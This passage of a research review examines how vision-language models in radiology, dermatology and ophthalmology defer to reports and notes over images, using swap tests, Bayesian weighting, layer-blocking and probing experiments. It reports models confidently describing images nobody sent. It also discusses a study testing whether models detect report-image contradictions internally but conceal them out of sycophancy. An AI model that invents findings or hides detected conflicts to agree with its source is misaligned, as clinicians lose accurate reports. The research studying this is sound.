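Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all images removed. On held-out questions it outscored every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. This result reflects how the benchmark is written, because the model was trained on more than half a million questions in the same style and learned which answers tend to go with which wording. MedGemma-27B-text had no such training on Lotfinia and colleagues' questions,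 and its balanced accuracy on those about findings was no better than chance.

Frontier models also describe images that nobody sent. On 200 questions about missing images, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it called the scan normal or declined to diagnose. In a hospital, a failed upload could therefore produce a plausible report with no error message. Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on most types of question. The researchers infer that a model behaving as though it had an image uses patterns in the wording that it does not use when told to guess, but they did not examine the model's internals to confirm this.

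The researchers deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions on each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% and below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The model may have scored below chance because it still relied on the wording, and the researchers had kept only questions for which the wording led it to a wrong answer. The deletion also removed questions that a model had guessed correctly, so the remaining set is harder than a fair sample of questions that need the image.

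### Adding the radiology report

In hospital use, the text is far more informative than a bare question. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues measured how much a report reduces the image's influence. They gave MedGemma-27B, an open-weight medical VLM, 3,199 chest X-rays from 293 patients in MIMIC-CXR, each with its own report. They asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each X-ray, 13 about particular findings and one about whether it showed any acute problem. They then swapped the X-rays and repeated the questions, with and without the report.

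Replacing the X-ray changed 4.26% of the 44,786 answers with the report and 20.94% without it. The difference is 16.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.6 to 17.7), so the report removed about four fifths of the image's effect on the answer.

Many of these answers should not change, because the old and new X-rays often show the same thing. The label for the finding in question differed in 9,347 pairs, or 21%. Without the report, the model changed 20.94% of its answers, which matches the rate of a perfect reader only by coincidence. In a run with a slightly different prompt, the model without the report changed 14.9% of its answers when the label differed and 17.7% when it did not. Either many changes had nothing to do with the finding, or the labels, which come from reports, do not capture what the images show.

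Predictions from a separate image classifier support the second explanation at least in part. Where the classifier predicted that the finding had appeared or disappeared, MedGemma-27B changed 37.4% of its answers without the report and 7.2% with it. Where the classifier predicted no change, the rates were 12.1% and 4.4%. The classifier is mediocre (its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.76), so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they indicate that the report suppressed many changes that the new image probably warranted.

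The effect was uneven across findings:

| Finding | Answers changed, with report | Answers changed, without report |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 5.2% | 29.6% |
| Enlarged heart | 6.1% | 26.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| Fracture | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| Atelectasis | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Support devices (tubes, pacemakers) | 11.0% | 1.4% |

For atelectasis and support devices, the pattern reversed. Without the report, the model answered "yes" to nearly every question about these two, whatever the X-ray looked like. The report made it answer "no" more often, so the image could affect its answers more. Pneumonia had the largest difference among the individual findings, and it is also the finding for which relying on text is easiest to defend.

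Other open-weight models behaved in the same way. The smaller MedGemma-4B changed 7.4% of its answers with the report and 22.5% without it. The researchers tested three more models on six findings that were neither very rare nor very common. The rates with and without the report were 6.0% and 19.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, 6.4% and 23.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, and 4.3% and 25.2% for LLaVA-NeXT, a general-purpose VLM built on the language model Mistral-7B. The report thus affected the larger Qwen model more than the smaller one. Without the report, none of the three interpreted the X-rays well, with balanced accuracy between 54% and 66% on the originals and close to 50% on the replacements. All these results come from a single hospital's X-rays and reports, and the study included no commercial API models.

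### Text that contains the answer

In a smaller version of their experiment, with one question per X-ray, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found that a report weakened the image's influence mostly by stating the answer, although its length and medical vocabulary also had some effect. Replacing the X-ray changed 10.3% of answers without a report and 1.4% with the full report. Neutral prose of the same length lowered the rate from 10.3% to 8.2%, while a single sentence stating the answer lowered it to 3.1%. When the researchers deleted only the report's sentences about the finding in question, the rate rose to 11.6%, about the same as with no report.

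Why would a model take the answer from the text when it also has the picture? Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, looked for the reason in the training data. They asked ten VLMs about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages, none of them medical, and added text that agreed with the image, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. They then took the cases in which a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone, and calculated

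text preference ratio = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the image).

With false text about everyday photographs, the ratio ranged from 9.6% for Claude Sonnet to 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Most of the open-weight models were above 50%, and the study's term for this tendency is "blind faith in text". The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The factors that raised or lowered the ratio are more likely to still apply. Text relevant to the question had more influence than obviously unrelated text. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 67.6% at 34 billion.

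Deng and colleagues trace the preference to an imbalance in training. Let N be the number of text-only training examples and M the number with images. Under certain assumptions, they derive limits on the model's expected error that, in simplified form, are

error on text-only inputs ≲ A + M/(N+M) × C

error on image-and-text inputs ≲ B + N/(N+M) × C.

A and B are the errors that would remain even with ideal training, and C measures how much learning from one kind of data interferes with the other. A further term, which shrinks as the data grow, is left out here. If a developer trains on nine text-only examples for every one with an image, the interference term has a weight of 90% for inputs with images and 10% for text-only inputs. Since VLMs start from language models trained on enormous amounts of text, N is normally much larger than M.

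The derivation makes the imbalance a plausible cause but does not prove it. The formulas give upper limits on the errors, and the actual errors may be far lower. The formulas also do not directly show which source a model follows when the image and text disagree. A fine-tuning experiment in the same study is stronger evidence that training matters. After training on only 1,000 examples, which included false and irrelevant text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%. Its accuracy with correct text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so it also used helpful information less. When the researchers left text-only examples out of this training, the model tended to reject text indiscriminately.

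*MIRAGE* similarly hypothesizes that, because training rewards a model for producing the right next token, the model can do well in training without learning to read the image if the question usually reveals the answer. Language can also override the image without misleading text. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which models sometimes answered from common knowledge when a picture contradicted it.

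The order of the inputs seems to matter less consistently. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5, a small open-weight model, followed the text more often when the text came before the image. In MedGemma-27B, putting the report first made almost no difference to the share of answers that changed when the report was included (4.9% instead of 4.7%). The share without the report fell because this order also put the question before the image, which reduced the report's measured effect from 12.4 to 7.8 points.

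### Stronger evidence or a heavier weight

A model may follow the text because it favours text as such, or because the text is clearer than the picture. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these two causes with a version of Bayes' rule. In logarithms, the multiplication of odds becomes an addition:

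s = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π.

Here s is the log-odds that the model gives the text's answer rather than the image's. The prior π is this log-odds when the model has only the question. The text evidence e_T is how far the text alone moves the log-odds from that prior, and e_V is the same shift for the image, usually negative because the image supports the other answer. The weights β_T and β_V show how much of each effect remains when the model has both sources. An unbiased observer would have weights of 1.

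Suppose the text contributes 3 and the image −2, with no prior preference. Even if the model weights the image at 1.2 and the text at 1, the total is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, so the model chooses the text's answer with a probability of about 65%.

Barua and colleagues tested four small open-weight VLMs on 2,765 questions about photographs, documents and street scenes, each with a passage that contradicted the picture. They blurred the pictures to different degrees and replaced growing shares of the passage with random words. They estimated how much weight each model gives to the picture and the text from cases in which at most one was damaged, then used those weights to predict the model's preferences when both were damaged. These predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows the more confident source explained only 45% to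 61%, so the models blend the two sources. The researchers conclude that much of the "blind faith" in text reflects stronger evidence in the text, which a model's weights can amplify or offset.

This would also explain why models do not always follow the text. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour and Aminnaseri (2025) built mismatched pairs of images and text from mathematics, science and picture descriptions. Models favoured the text on simple questions and moved towards the image as the questions became more complex. Depending on the task and model, the gap between the shares of answers that followed each source ranged from 56.8 percentage points in favour of the image to 74.4 in favour of the text.

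A radiology report is about as strong as textual evidence gets, because "large left pleural effusion" leaves little to interpret, and the models above read X-rays poorly. But the report's strength cannot fully explain why it displaces the image in MedGemma-27B. If the evidence simply added up with weights of 1, replacing the X-ray would shift the log-odds of "yes" by the same amount with or without the report. Fewer answers would change with the report only because it had already pushed the model far to one side. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found that the shift averaged 2.31 without the report and 0.69 with it, a fall of 70%. This corresponds to an image weight of roughly 0.3 in the formula. The conversion is crude, since the researchers calculated the shift from the lowercase words "yes" and "no", which the model rarely produces. It also assumes that the report and image are independent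 evidence, but a reader who believes that an expert wrote the report from this very X-ray has good reason to discount their own impression of it.

### Cutting off access to the report

With an open-weight model, researchers can also intervene inside the network. MedGemma-27B processes its input in 62 successive layers. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues blocked the other text tokens from attending to the report from a chosen layer through the last. They did this for 400 cases with one question each and again counted how many answers changed when they replaced the X-ray.

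| Report blocked from | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Never (report fully available) | 1.50% |
| Layer 0 onwards | 7.75% |
| Layer 20 onwards | 12.25% |
| Layer 22 onwards | 14.00% |
| Layer 28 onwards | 2.00% |
| No report in the prompt | 12.00% |

Blocking the report early restored much of the image's influence, but blocking it from layer 28 or later did almost nothing, because by then the model no longer needed direct access to the report. Blocking any single layer had little effect, so the report's content probably travels by several routes.

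The experiment does not show where the model makes its decision or stops using the report, because information that other tokens copied from the report in an early layer remains available after a later block. The peak at layer 22 is also misleading. When the researchers blocked the question and instructions instead of the report, answers also became unstable, but only for blocks starting between layers 22 and 27. In that range, a changed answer may mean that the model is no longer answering the question. The researchers therefore limit their claim about the report to blocks starting between layers 0 and 20. Even there, a changed answer is not necessarily a correct reading of the new X-ray.

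The researchers' other attempts to look inside the model failed. Reading a provisional answer from each layer was unreliable until layer 46. Transplanting internal states from runs without the report worked no better with states from the same patient than with states from a different one.

### Does the model detect the mismatch?

When a report does not match the X-ray, a model might detect the conflict without mentioning it, or it might not detect it at all. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities. Using chest X-rays from an Indiana University collection, they paired normal X-rays with abnormal reports and abnormal X-rays with normal reports. They then asked four open-weight VLMs whether the visual evidence supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive.

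No model reported a contradiction in any mismatched pair. Qwen2-VL labeled the report as supported in at least 99% of cases, and InternVL2-8B did so in 79% to 99%, depending on the type of mismatch. This result is weaker evidence for the two LLaVA models, because between 26% and 79% of their replies did not follow the required format and gave no verdict.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to distinguish matched from mismatched pairs. Its AUROC was between 0.638 and 0.654 for the four models, where chance is 0.5. BiomedCLIP, a contrastive model that only compares the image with the text, reached 0.595 in one comparison. So the models' internal states contain weak information about the mismatch that never appears in their answers.

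This gap may arise because the model detects the contradiction but conceals it out of sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer in order to agree with a user or a quoted source. Alternatively, the model may be uncertain, with something in the network responding to the mismatch too weakly to produce a judgement. Better instructions might get the model to report the contradiction in the first case, but in the second it has no judgement to report.

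Eldagla and colleagues ran two tests on InternVL2-8B. In the steering test, they subtracted the model's average internal state for matched pairs from its average for mismatched pairs, and added the difference to the network while it answered. If the model detected contradictions internally without reporting them, amplifying this signal should make it report them. The model reported no contradictions at any of the seven strengths tested. "Inconclusive" verdicts rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, and "supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1%. In the forced-choice test, they removed the "inconclusive" option. The model then reported a contradiction in 3.0% of the normal X-rays paired with abnormal reports and in none of the other mismatches, compared with 1.3% of the matched pairs.

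The researchers take both results as evidence of uncertainty, and the steering test points that way. But the direction they amplified comes from a weak signal and may not represent conflict. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tried steering MedGemma-27B, their chosen direction worked no better than a random one until the steering was strong enough to damage the answers. The forced-choice test does little to distinguish uncertainty from sycophancy. A sycophantic model would still say "supports", though an undecided one might be expected to say "contradicts" more than 3% of the time. The result fits a model that strongly tends to agree, whatever the cause.

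Nobody has checked whether the probe could do as well from the report alone, which might be possible if mismatched reports differ in style or content from matched ones. Probes can also fail on new patients. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues trained one on MedGemma-27B, and its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.46, no better than chance, when they applied it to 650 new patients.

Eldagla and colleagues also found that text tokens in InternVL2-8B gave slightly less attention to the image in mismatched pairs (AUC 0.438, where 0.5 would mean no difference). They interpret this as reduced reliance on an image that conflicts with the text, but the evidence is correlational. A simpler explanation, which they leave to future work, is that the models, all from 2023 or 2024, may not read X-rays well enough to tell that the report is wrong. Concealment looks unlikely on present evidence, but these tests do not separate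 uncertainty about a conflict from failure to see the finding.

### When following the report is sensible

The main objection to all these measurements is that a model that relies on an accurate report may be doing the right thing. A radiologist's report is an expert reading of the image, so unlike a fever or a cough, it is evidence about what the image shows. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues raise this point against their own results. In their data, MedGemma-27B reached a balanced accuracy of 77.0% with the report alone, 66.5% with the X-ray alone and 71.7% with both. This comparison favours the report because the labels come from the reports, but few people would expect the model to read X-rays better than a radiologist.

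The objection holds only when the report is more reliable than the model's own reading of the image. Suppose the report is right about a finding 95% of the time, the model's reading is right 65% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when the report is right and the reading wrong (0.95 × 0.35 = 0.3325) or the other way round (0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325). The report is then right in 91% of disagreements, so the model would do better to follow it every time. If the report is months old and right only half the time, it is right in just 35% of disagreements, and the model would do worse by always following it. A sensible reader would therefore rely on the report less when there was reason to doubt it. MedGemma-27B barely reduced its reliance, even when the prompt warned that the report might be wrong.

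Less authoritative text also helps. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images, with and without the patient's age, sex and main complaint. This information raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% to 24.0%. It also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones, and the models often justified their answers with the symptoms without mentioning any specific feature of the image. The share of replies with invented image findings fell from 81% to 67%. This could happen even if the models interpreted the images no better, because a model that has guessed the right disease from the symptoms will describe its typical signs, which are more likely to be in the image.

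Low image sensitivity is therefore an error only when the report is wrong about the image shown and the model could have read that image correctly. In 800 of the MedGemma-27B comparisons, the original X-ray and its replacement had different labels, which a radiologist had assigned by hand from the reports. With the original report still in the prompt, the model's answer agreed with the replacement's label 37.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 51.9% without the report, so the report had drawn the model away from the image, but the model did little better than a coin toss without it.

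## When a report or note contradicts the image

To see whether a VLM follows the image or the record, researchers create image-text conflicts, in which the record implies one answer and the image supports another. They either attach a real document from a different patient or rewrite the patient's own document to state the wrong finding.

### Another patient's text

In 2025, Restrepo and colleagues tested six open-weight VLMs on 10,000 chest X-rays with their radiology reports and 2,000 laser scans of the retina with clinical notes. The models had to classify each X-ray as normal or abnormal, and each eye as healthy or having glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. In one example, a model correctly found no condition on an X-ray. It changed its answer to "pneumonia" when the researchers swapped in a report from a patient with the opposite label, but kept its original answer when they swapped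 the X-ray instead. Swapping the reports turned more than 60% of all chest X-ray cases from right to wrong for two of the models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5.

The models were also confident in these wrong answers. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by the probability that the model gave to "yes" or "no", and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

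where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the number of all answers. If a model is 90% sure of answers that are right 20% of the time, that bin contributes a gap of 70 points. Contradictory text raised the error. For LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2 it inverted the relation, so that higher confidence went with lower accuracy. A hospital that relied on confidence scores to pick out doubtful answers would therefore miss many of these errors.

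Restrepo and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half abnormal, with eight models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With the patient's own text, accuracy ranged from 66% to 83%. With text from a patient with the opposite label, it fell to between 17% and 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the image hardly changed accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, always scored against the original patient's label.

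| Model | Own image and text | Opposite text | Opposite image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% |
| MedGemma-4B | 76% | 28% | 72% | 81% |

If a model ignored the image, its accuracy with the opposite text (last column) would be 100% minus its accuracy with text only, because it would follow the new text as often as it followed the old one. That predicts 17% for Gemini 3 Pro, 17% for GPT-5 and 20% for Qwen2-VL, and the measured values are 17%, 18% and 20%. So in this test the two frontier models behaved almost as if they had received no X-ray. They could read X-rays to some extent, since they scored 68% and 67% from the image alone, but this ability had almost no effect on their answers once text was present. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 scored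 50% from the image alone, so they showed no ability to read the X-rays. MedGemma-4B scored 9 percentage points above the prediction with the opposite text, which suggests that the image still influenced its answers.

Swapping in an opposite-label X-ray had a much larger effect in tests that supplied no report. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, it changed about half of the correct answers of the systems that used the image at all. Here, with a report supplied, it turned between 2.0% and 15.5% of cases from right to wrong. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the models and questions differ.

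### Checking the published flip rates

The mismatch between formula and figures described earlier for Gemini 3 Pro occurs throughout the 2026 study. Every rate in the table is below the smallest value the printed formula allows.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Smallest possible harmful flip rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 points | 80% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65 points | 78% | 61.9% |
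| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61 points | 75% | 62.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 48 points | 63% | 59.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | at least 32 points | 48% | 31.3% |

Dividing by all cases, as the 2025 study does, resolves most of the mismatch. The flip rate must then be at least as large as the fall in accuracy, and the published rates for Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-VL and MedGemma meet this minimum. Janus-Pro's rate is less than a point too low, which rounding can explain. GPT-5's rate is still about three points too low. GPT-5 was the only model that the researchers could not set to give the same output every time, so its accuracy and flip rate may come from different runs, but that is a guess.

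The choice of denominator affects the comparison between models. If the published rates are shares of all cases, dividing them by initial accuracy gives harmful flip rates of about 80% for Gemini 3 Pro, 79% for MedGemma-4B, 77% for Qwen2-VL and 47% for Janus-Pro. MedGemma's six-point advantage over Gemini then nearly disappears, because it came mostly from the fact that MedGemma started with fewer correct answers. Restrepo and colleagues write that contradictory text overturned between one third and two thirds of correct answers, but the recalculated range is closer to one half to four fifths.

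### What the swapped text already states

How serious this result is depends on whether the models were given reports or histories, which the study doesn't make clear. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right 83% of the time without seeing the X-ray. A history such as "fever and cough, rule out pneumonia" rarely settles whether an X-ray is normal, so the text must have stated or strongly implied the answer in most cases. Complete reports should have produced an even higher score, because the labels in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (2024), the edition of the X-ray collection with structured labels, come from the reports themselves. Restrepo and colleagues say in the 2025 study that they put reports into the prompt and that some were inconclusive, which would fit a score in the eighties.

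If the text is a report, a correct answer in the conflict test means that the model rejected an expert's description in favour of its own reading of the image. For Gemini 3 Pro, following the report is usually the better choice. Its accuracy is 83% from the text and 68% from the image, so if the errors are independent, the text is right in about 70% of disagreements. The test contains only the other 30%. The model lacks a way to recognise when the report is wrong, for instance when it describes a large effusion but the film is plainly clear. The averages don't show how often a conflict was that obvious.

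If the text is a history, the models' behaviour is harder to defend. A patient with "known heart failure, short of breath" can have a normal X-ray, so a model that labels that X-ray "abnormal" because of the history is reporting a suspicion as a finding.

Whether an answer is wrong also depends on its purpose. Restrepo and colleagues present the task as disease phenotyping, in which staff assign standard diagnostic codes to a patient's visit so that others can search and analyse the records. Coders rightly use the whole record for this. But the test scores every answer against the image's label, so it marks as wrong some answers that would be reasonable for a coder, provided the text belonged to the patient.

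The accuracy figures also combine two errors with different consequences. A report of disease attached to a normal X-ray can lead to unnecessary treatment, while a normal report attached to an abnormal X-ray can leave a disease untreated. Eldagla and colleagues, whose four older models never reported a contradiction, measured the two cases separately. InternVL2-8B called the evidence inconclusive for 14.8% of the normal X-rays with abnormal reports, but for only 2.7% of the abnormal X-rays with normal reports. For these abnormal X-rays, the rate was 0.4% when the researchers chose the normal report most similar to the real one.

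### From image to misleading note to answer

In Lee and colleagues' MC-CXR test set, the misleading document changes only the finding. An invented case that follows their rules shows how the test works.

Suppose the X-ray shows a moderate pleural effusion on the left. The prompt tells the model that it is a radiologist classifying a chest X-ray, lists 12 findings labelled A to L and asks for a single letter. The model correctly answers F, pleural effusion, from the image alone, so the case is included when calculating that model's harmful flip rate.

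The radiologist has also prepared a reliable draft note: "Moderate left pleural effusion, increased since the previous study. No pneumothorax." For the misleading version, the radiologist picks consolidation and writes: "Moderate left consolidation, increased since the previous study. No pneumothorax." The model receives the same X-ray and 12 options with this note, and answers D, consolidation. This is a harmful flip, and it is also a context-aligned error because the answer matches the note.

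If the model had chosen H (lung opacity), the flip would not count as context-aligned, even though consolidation is a form of lung opacity and the note would probably have caused the change. Several options overlap, so the context-aligned error rate may understate how often the text determined the answer.

### How much each document moves the answer

Lee and colleagues tested ten VLMs on every version of the 240 cases. The table shows harmful flip rates averaged over the models, and the last column gives the share of harmful flips under misleading context in which the model chose the suggested finding.

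| Added item | Reliable version | Misleading version | Difference | Flips to the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft note on the current X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% | 64.8 points | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 32.8 points | 64.7% |
| Reason for the scan | 31.3% | 45.6% | 14.3 points | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 6.5 points | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the current X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 19.3 points | 16.5% |

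With the reliable version as a control, about five sixths of the draft note's effect remains, but only about a third remains for the reason for the scan.

Lee and colleagues report that the ten models together gave 570 correct answers from the image alone. With the rewritten draft note, 428 of these answers became wrong. In 368 cases, almost two thirds of the 570, the model switched to the incorrect finding named in the note.

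A sensible reader would be influenced by the three kinds of text in the same order. A draft note describes the current X-ray, an earlier report describes the patient in the past, and the reason for the scan only mentions what a doctor suspected. The models may be responding to this difference in relevance, or to how directly each text names a finding. Lee and colleagues did not vary the authority or assertiveness of the texts separately, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Misleading earlier reports still overturned six in ten correct answers, although they should have had little effect on how the models read the current X-ray.

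The wording of the question makes the flips somewhat more excusable. The prompt asks the model to "choose the most likely finding", which could mean weighing all the evidence, and some options, such as pneumonia, are diagnoses that depend partly on symptoms. The models also averaged only 23.7% accuracy from the image alone, compared with 66.2% with the reliable draft note, so relying on a draft would usually help them. The test therefore shows that these models will repeat an error in a draft, but it is weaker evidence that they weigh the draft irrationally.

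### Why reliable documents change answers too

Across the five reliable items in the table, models changed an average of 28.8% of their correct image-only answers to incorrect ones. This seems strange because the added material was supposed to agree with the image.

This is partly because "reliable" mostly means authentic. The radiologist had to reconstruct two of the reasons for the scan, but the other reasons, the earlier reports and the earlier X-rays come unaltered from the patient's file. Nobody checked that this unaltered material points to the correct finding, so some of it may never have agreed with the current image. The draft note, which states the current finding, has by far the lowest flip rate.

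Lucky guesses account for another part. From the image alone, Llama-3.2-11B scored no better than chance and Gemma-3-12B scored only slightly better, so most of their 42 combined correct answers were probably guesses. The average weights each model equally, so these two affect it as much as models with three or four times as many correct answers.

Arrows had the highest flip rate of the reliable items, 42.4%, even though each arrow pointed at the real abnormality. An arrow changes the image itself, and the models may not have learned what such marks mean. The rate also covers different cases from the other items' rates, because normal X-rays had no abnormality for the radiologist to point at.

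Even with the reliable draft note, the models changed 13.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones and still got a third of all questions wrong. A likely reason is that the answer options overlap, since a note that describes a consolidation also gives some support to "pneumonia" and "lung opacity". Lee and colleagues also corrected the original label in about one in nine cases, and in those cases a note based on the report could name something other than the corrected finding.

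Reliable documents raised the models' average accuracy despite a harmful flip rate of 28.8%. With the patient's real earlier report, the models lost 28.1% of their correct answers but corrected more answers than they spoiled, so average accuracy rose from 23.7% to 33.2%. With the real reason for the scan instead, accuracy rose to 29.9%.

Doctors' ordinary notes have a similar double effect outside radiology. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs on photographs from 5,811 skin consultations at an American hospital. For 2,351 of these, they also had the referring clinician's unaltered notes. The models named up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if it included the dermatologist's diagnosis. The notes raised accuracy from 24.7% to 38.9% for GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, and from 13.4% to 28.8% for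 the open-weight MedGemma-4B.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how often adding a note made a model get a case wrong after it had diagnosed it correctly from the image alone. When the clinician proposed a diagnosis in the note, GPT-4.1 lost 23.0% of its correct answers and MedGemma-4B lost 42.0%. When the note only described the patient, they lost 32.8% and 38.9%. The researchers attribute the losses to misleading or incomplete notes, but the rates cover good and bad notes together, so they do not measure the effect of a wrong suggestion. The highest rate, 84.2% for an older model called SkinGPT-4, is also imprecise. It appears to rest on 19 photographs, because the model diagnosed fewer than 2% of cases correctly from the image.

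These results suggest that adding a document to a difficult image question makes a model lose roughly a quarter to a third of its correct answers, even when nobody has planted an error.

### Misleading text and misleading images

Misleading images also changed many answers in MC-CXR, but the new answers rarely matched the finding that the image was meant to suggest. Across all ten models, 713 of 956 flips under misleading text matched the suggested finding (74.6%), compared with 78 of 443 flips under misleading images (17.6%). The gap is 57.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 50.9 to 62.8), and its direction is the same in every model. It shrinks to 47.7 points without the draft note and is about 56 points without the models that scored below 20% from the image alone.

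Lee and colleagues describe this as a stronger directional pull from text, but they acknowledge that the visual cues may simply have been weaker. The study's design makes that likely. The misleading earlier X-ray came from another patient, who had the suggested finding and lacked the correct one. It could mislead a model in the intended direction only if the model recognised the suggested finding, and these models recognised findings on fewer than one X-ray in four. The researchers did not test whether the models could identify the suggested finding from the misleading X-ray alone. The arrow is an even weaker cue because it marks a location without identifying what is there, whereas the note states the finding in words that nearly match one of the options.

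The 57-point gap shows that written errors reappear recognisably in the model's answers, while misleading images mostly confuse it. The gap does not show that a model prefers text to an image it can read equally well. Testing that would require text and images that are equally easy for the model to interpret, such as a vague note that contradicts an X-ray the model reads correctly by itself.

### How far the MC-CXR numbers can be trusted

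The main limit on these conclusions is that the models read images poorly, which left only 20 to 86 initially correct answers per model. The highest agreement with the correct labels was a Cohen's κ of only 0.282, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that read X-rays as well as a radiologist might change its answers far less often, or it might defer to the note just as often. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro read X-rays better than chance in the swap test and still deferred, but that test had only two possible answers.

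The radiologist who prepared all the cases also co-wrote the study. Using one person keeps the cases consistent, but they all reflect that person's sense of what is plausible. The second radiologist, who reviewed 51 cases, agreed that every rewritten reason for the scan and every rewritten earlier report implied the intended wrong finding. But that radiologist judged that the earlier reports implied nothing else in only 37 cases, compared with 44 for the reasons for the scan and all 51 for the draft notes. Stray findings in the earlier reports could have caused some flips to a different answer, which may partly explain why these flips matched the suggestion less often than those under the draft notes.

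The models also had little room to reason before answering. The open-weight models could produce at most eight tokens, and the researchers set the commercial models to minimal reasoning. In a small follow-up, GPT-5.5 flipped considerably less often when instructed to prefer the image in a conflict, so the reported rates are specific to the prompt used.

### A small test on retinal photographs

Most of this evidence comes from chest X-rays in a single American collection. *When Prompts Mislead* (Park and Park, 2026) tested a similar conflict on photographs of the retina. FundusExpert-1B, an open-weight VLM for eye images with only 1 billion parameters, classified 100 photographs as showing either bleeding or drusen (yellow deposits under the retina). Half showed bleeding and half drusen, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

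The researchers first helped the model by drawing an outline around the abnormality. They then added one sentence stating that the findings suggested bleeding or drusen.

| Input | Bleeding recognised | Drusen recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 34% | 82% | 58% |
| With outline | 56% | 94% | 75% |
| With outline and true sentence | 72% | 98% | 85% |
| With outline and false sentence | 26% | 66% | 46% |
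| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 8% | 64% | 36% |

The false sentence lowered accuracy by 29 points, so at least 39% of the answers that were correct with the outline became wrong. The model still answered correctly in 46 of 100 cases. It would have scored 0% if it had always followed the sentence, which was false in every case.

Asking the model to describe the lesions step by step before answering led to more errors. Almost all of the additional errors were in photographs of bleeding, where correct answers fell from 13 of 50 to 4, while those for drusen fell from 33 to 32. Park and Park suggest that the model wrote descriptions to fit the false claim. But the model had favoured drusen from the start, and the false sentence in the photographs of bleeding also named drusen, so the reasoning may have strengthened this preference as well as the influence of the text.

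Even a sentence that made no claim about the photograph had some effect. In a separate experiment without outlines, the researchers added a textbook description of one condition. With a description of drusen, the model recognised 90% of drusen cases, up from 82%, and 22% of bleeding cases, down from 34%. With a description of bleeding, it recognised only 72% of drusen cases, while its recognition of bleeding was almost unchanged at 36%. There were 50 photographs of each condition, so these are changes of one to six cases and need confirmation in a larger set.

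Park and Park checked whether the model could use marks on an image. It detected a blue marker and named its colour on all 30 normal photographs, and located it correctly on 27. Every photograph in this check had a marker, so a model that always answered "yes" and "blue" would have passed the detection and colour tests, but not the location test. Commercial software from the researchers' own company, VUNO, produced the outlines in the main experiment, and no specialist verified them. Where an outline was wrong, the sentence contradicted a poor cue. The researchers call their work a case study, and results from a model this small reveal little about how larger ones would handle the same conflict.

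## When old, retrieved or forged documents are added

Old reports, reports from patients with similar scans, and documents that users upload are often irrelevant to what the current image shows, so ideally they would not change the model's answer.

### Old reports about other parts of the body

Restrepo and colleagues tested the effect of old reports in their 2026 study of 1,000 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, GPT-5 wrote five earlier reports: a brain MRI, a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. All five were dated 3 to 12 months before the current X-ray and had the opposite overall result (normal or abnormal) to it. The researchers placed one to five of these reports before the current X-ray and its own report, then asked again whether the X-ray was abnormal.

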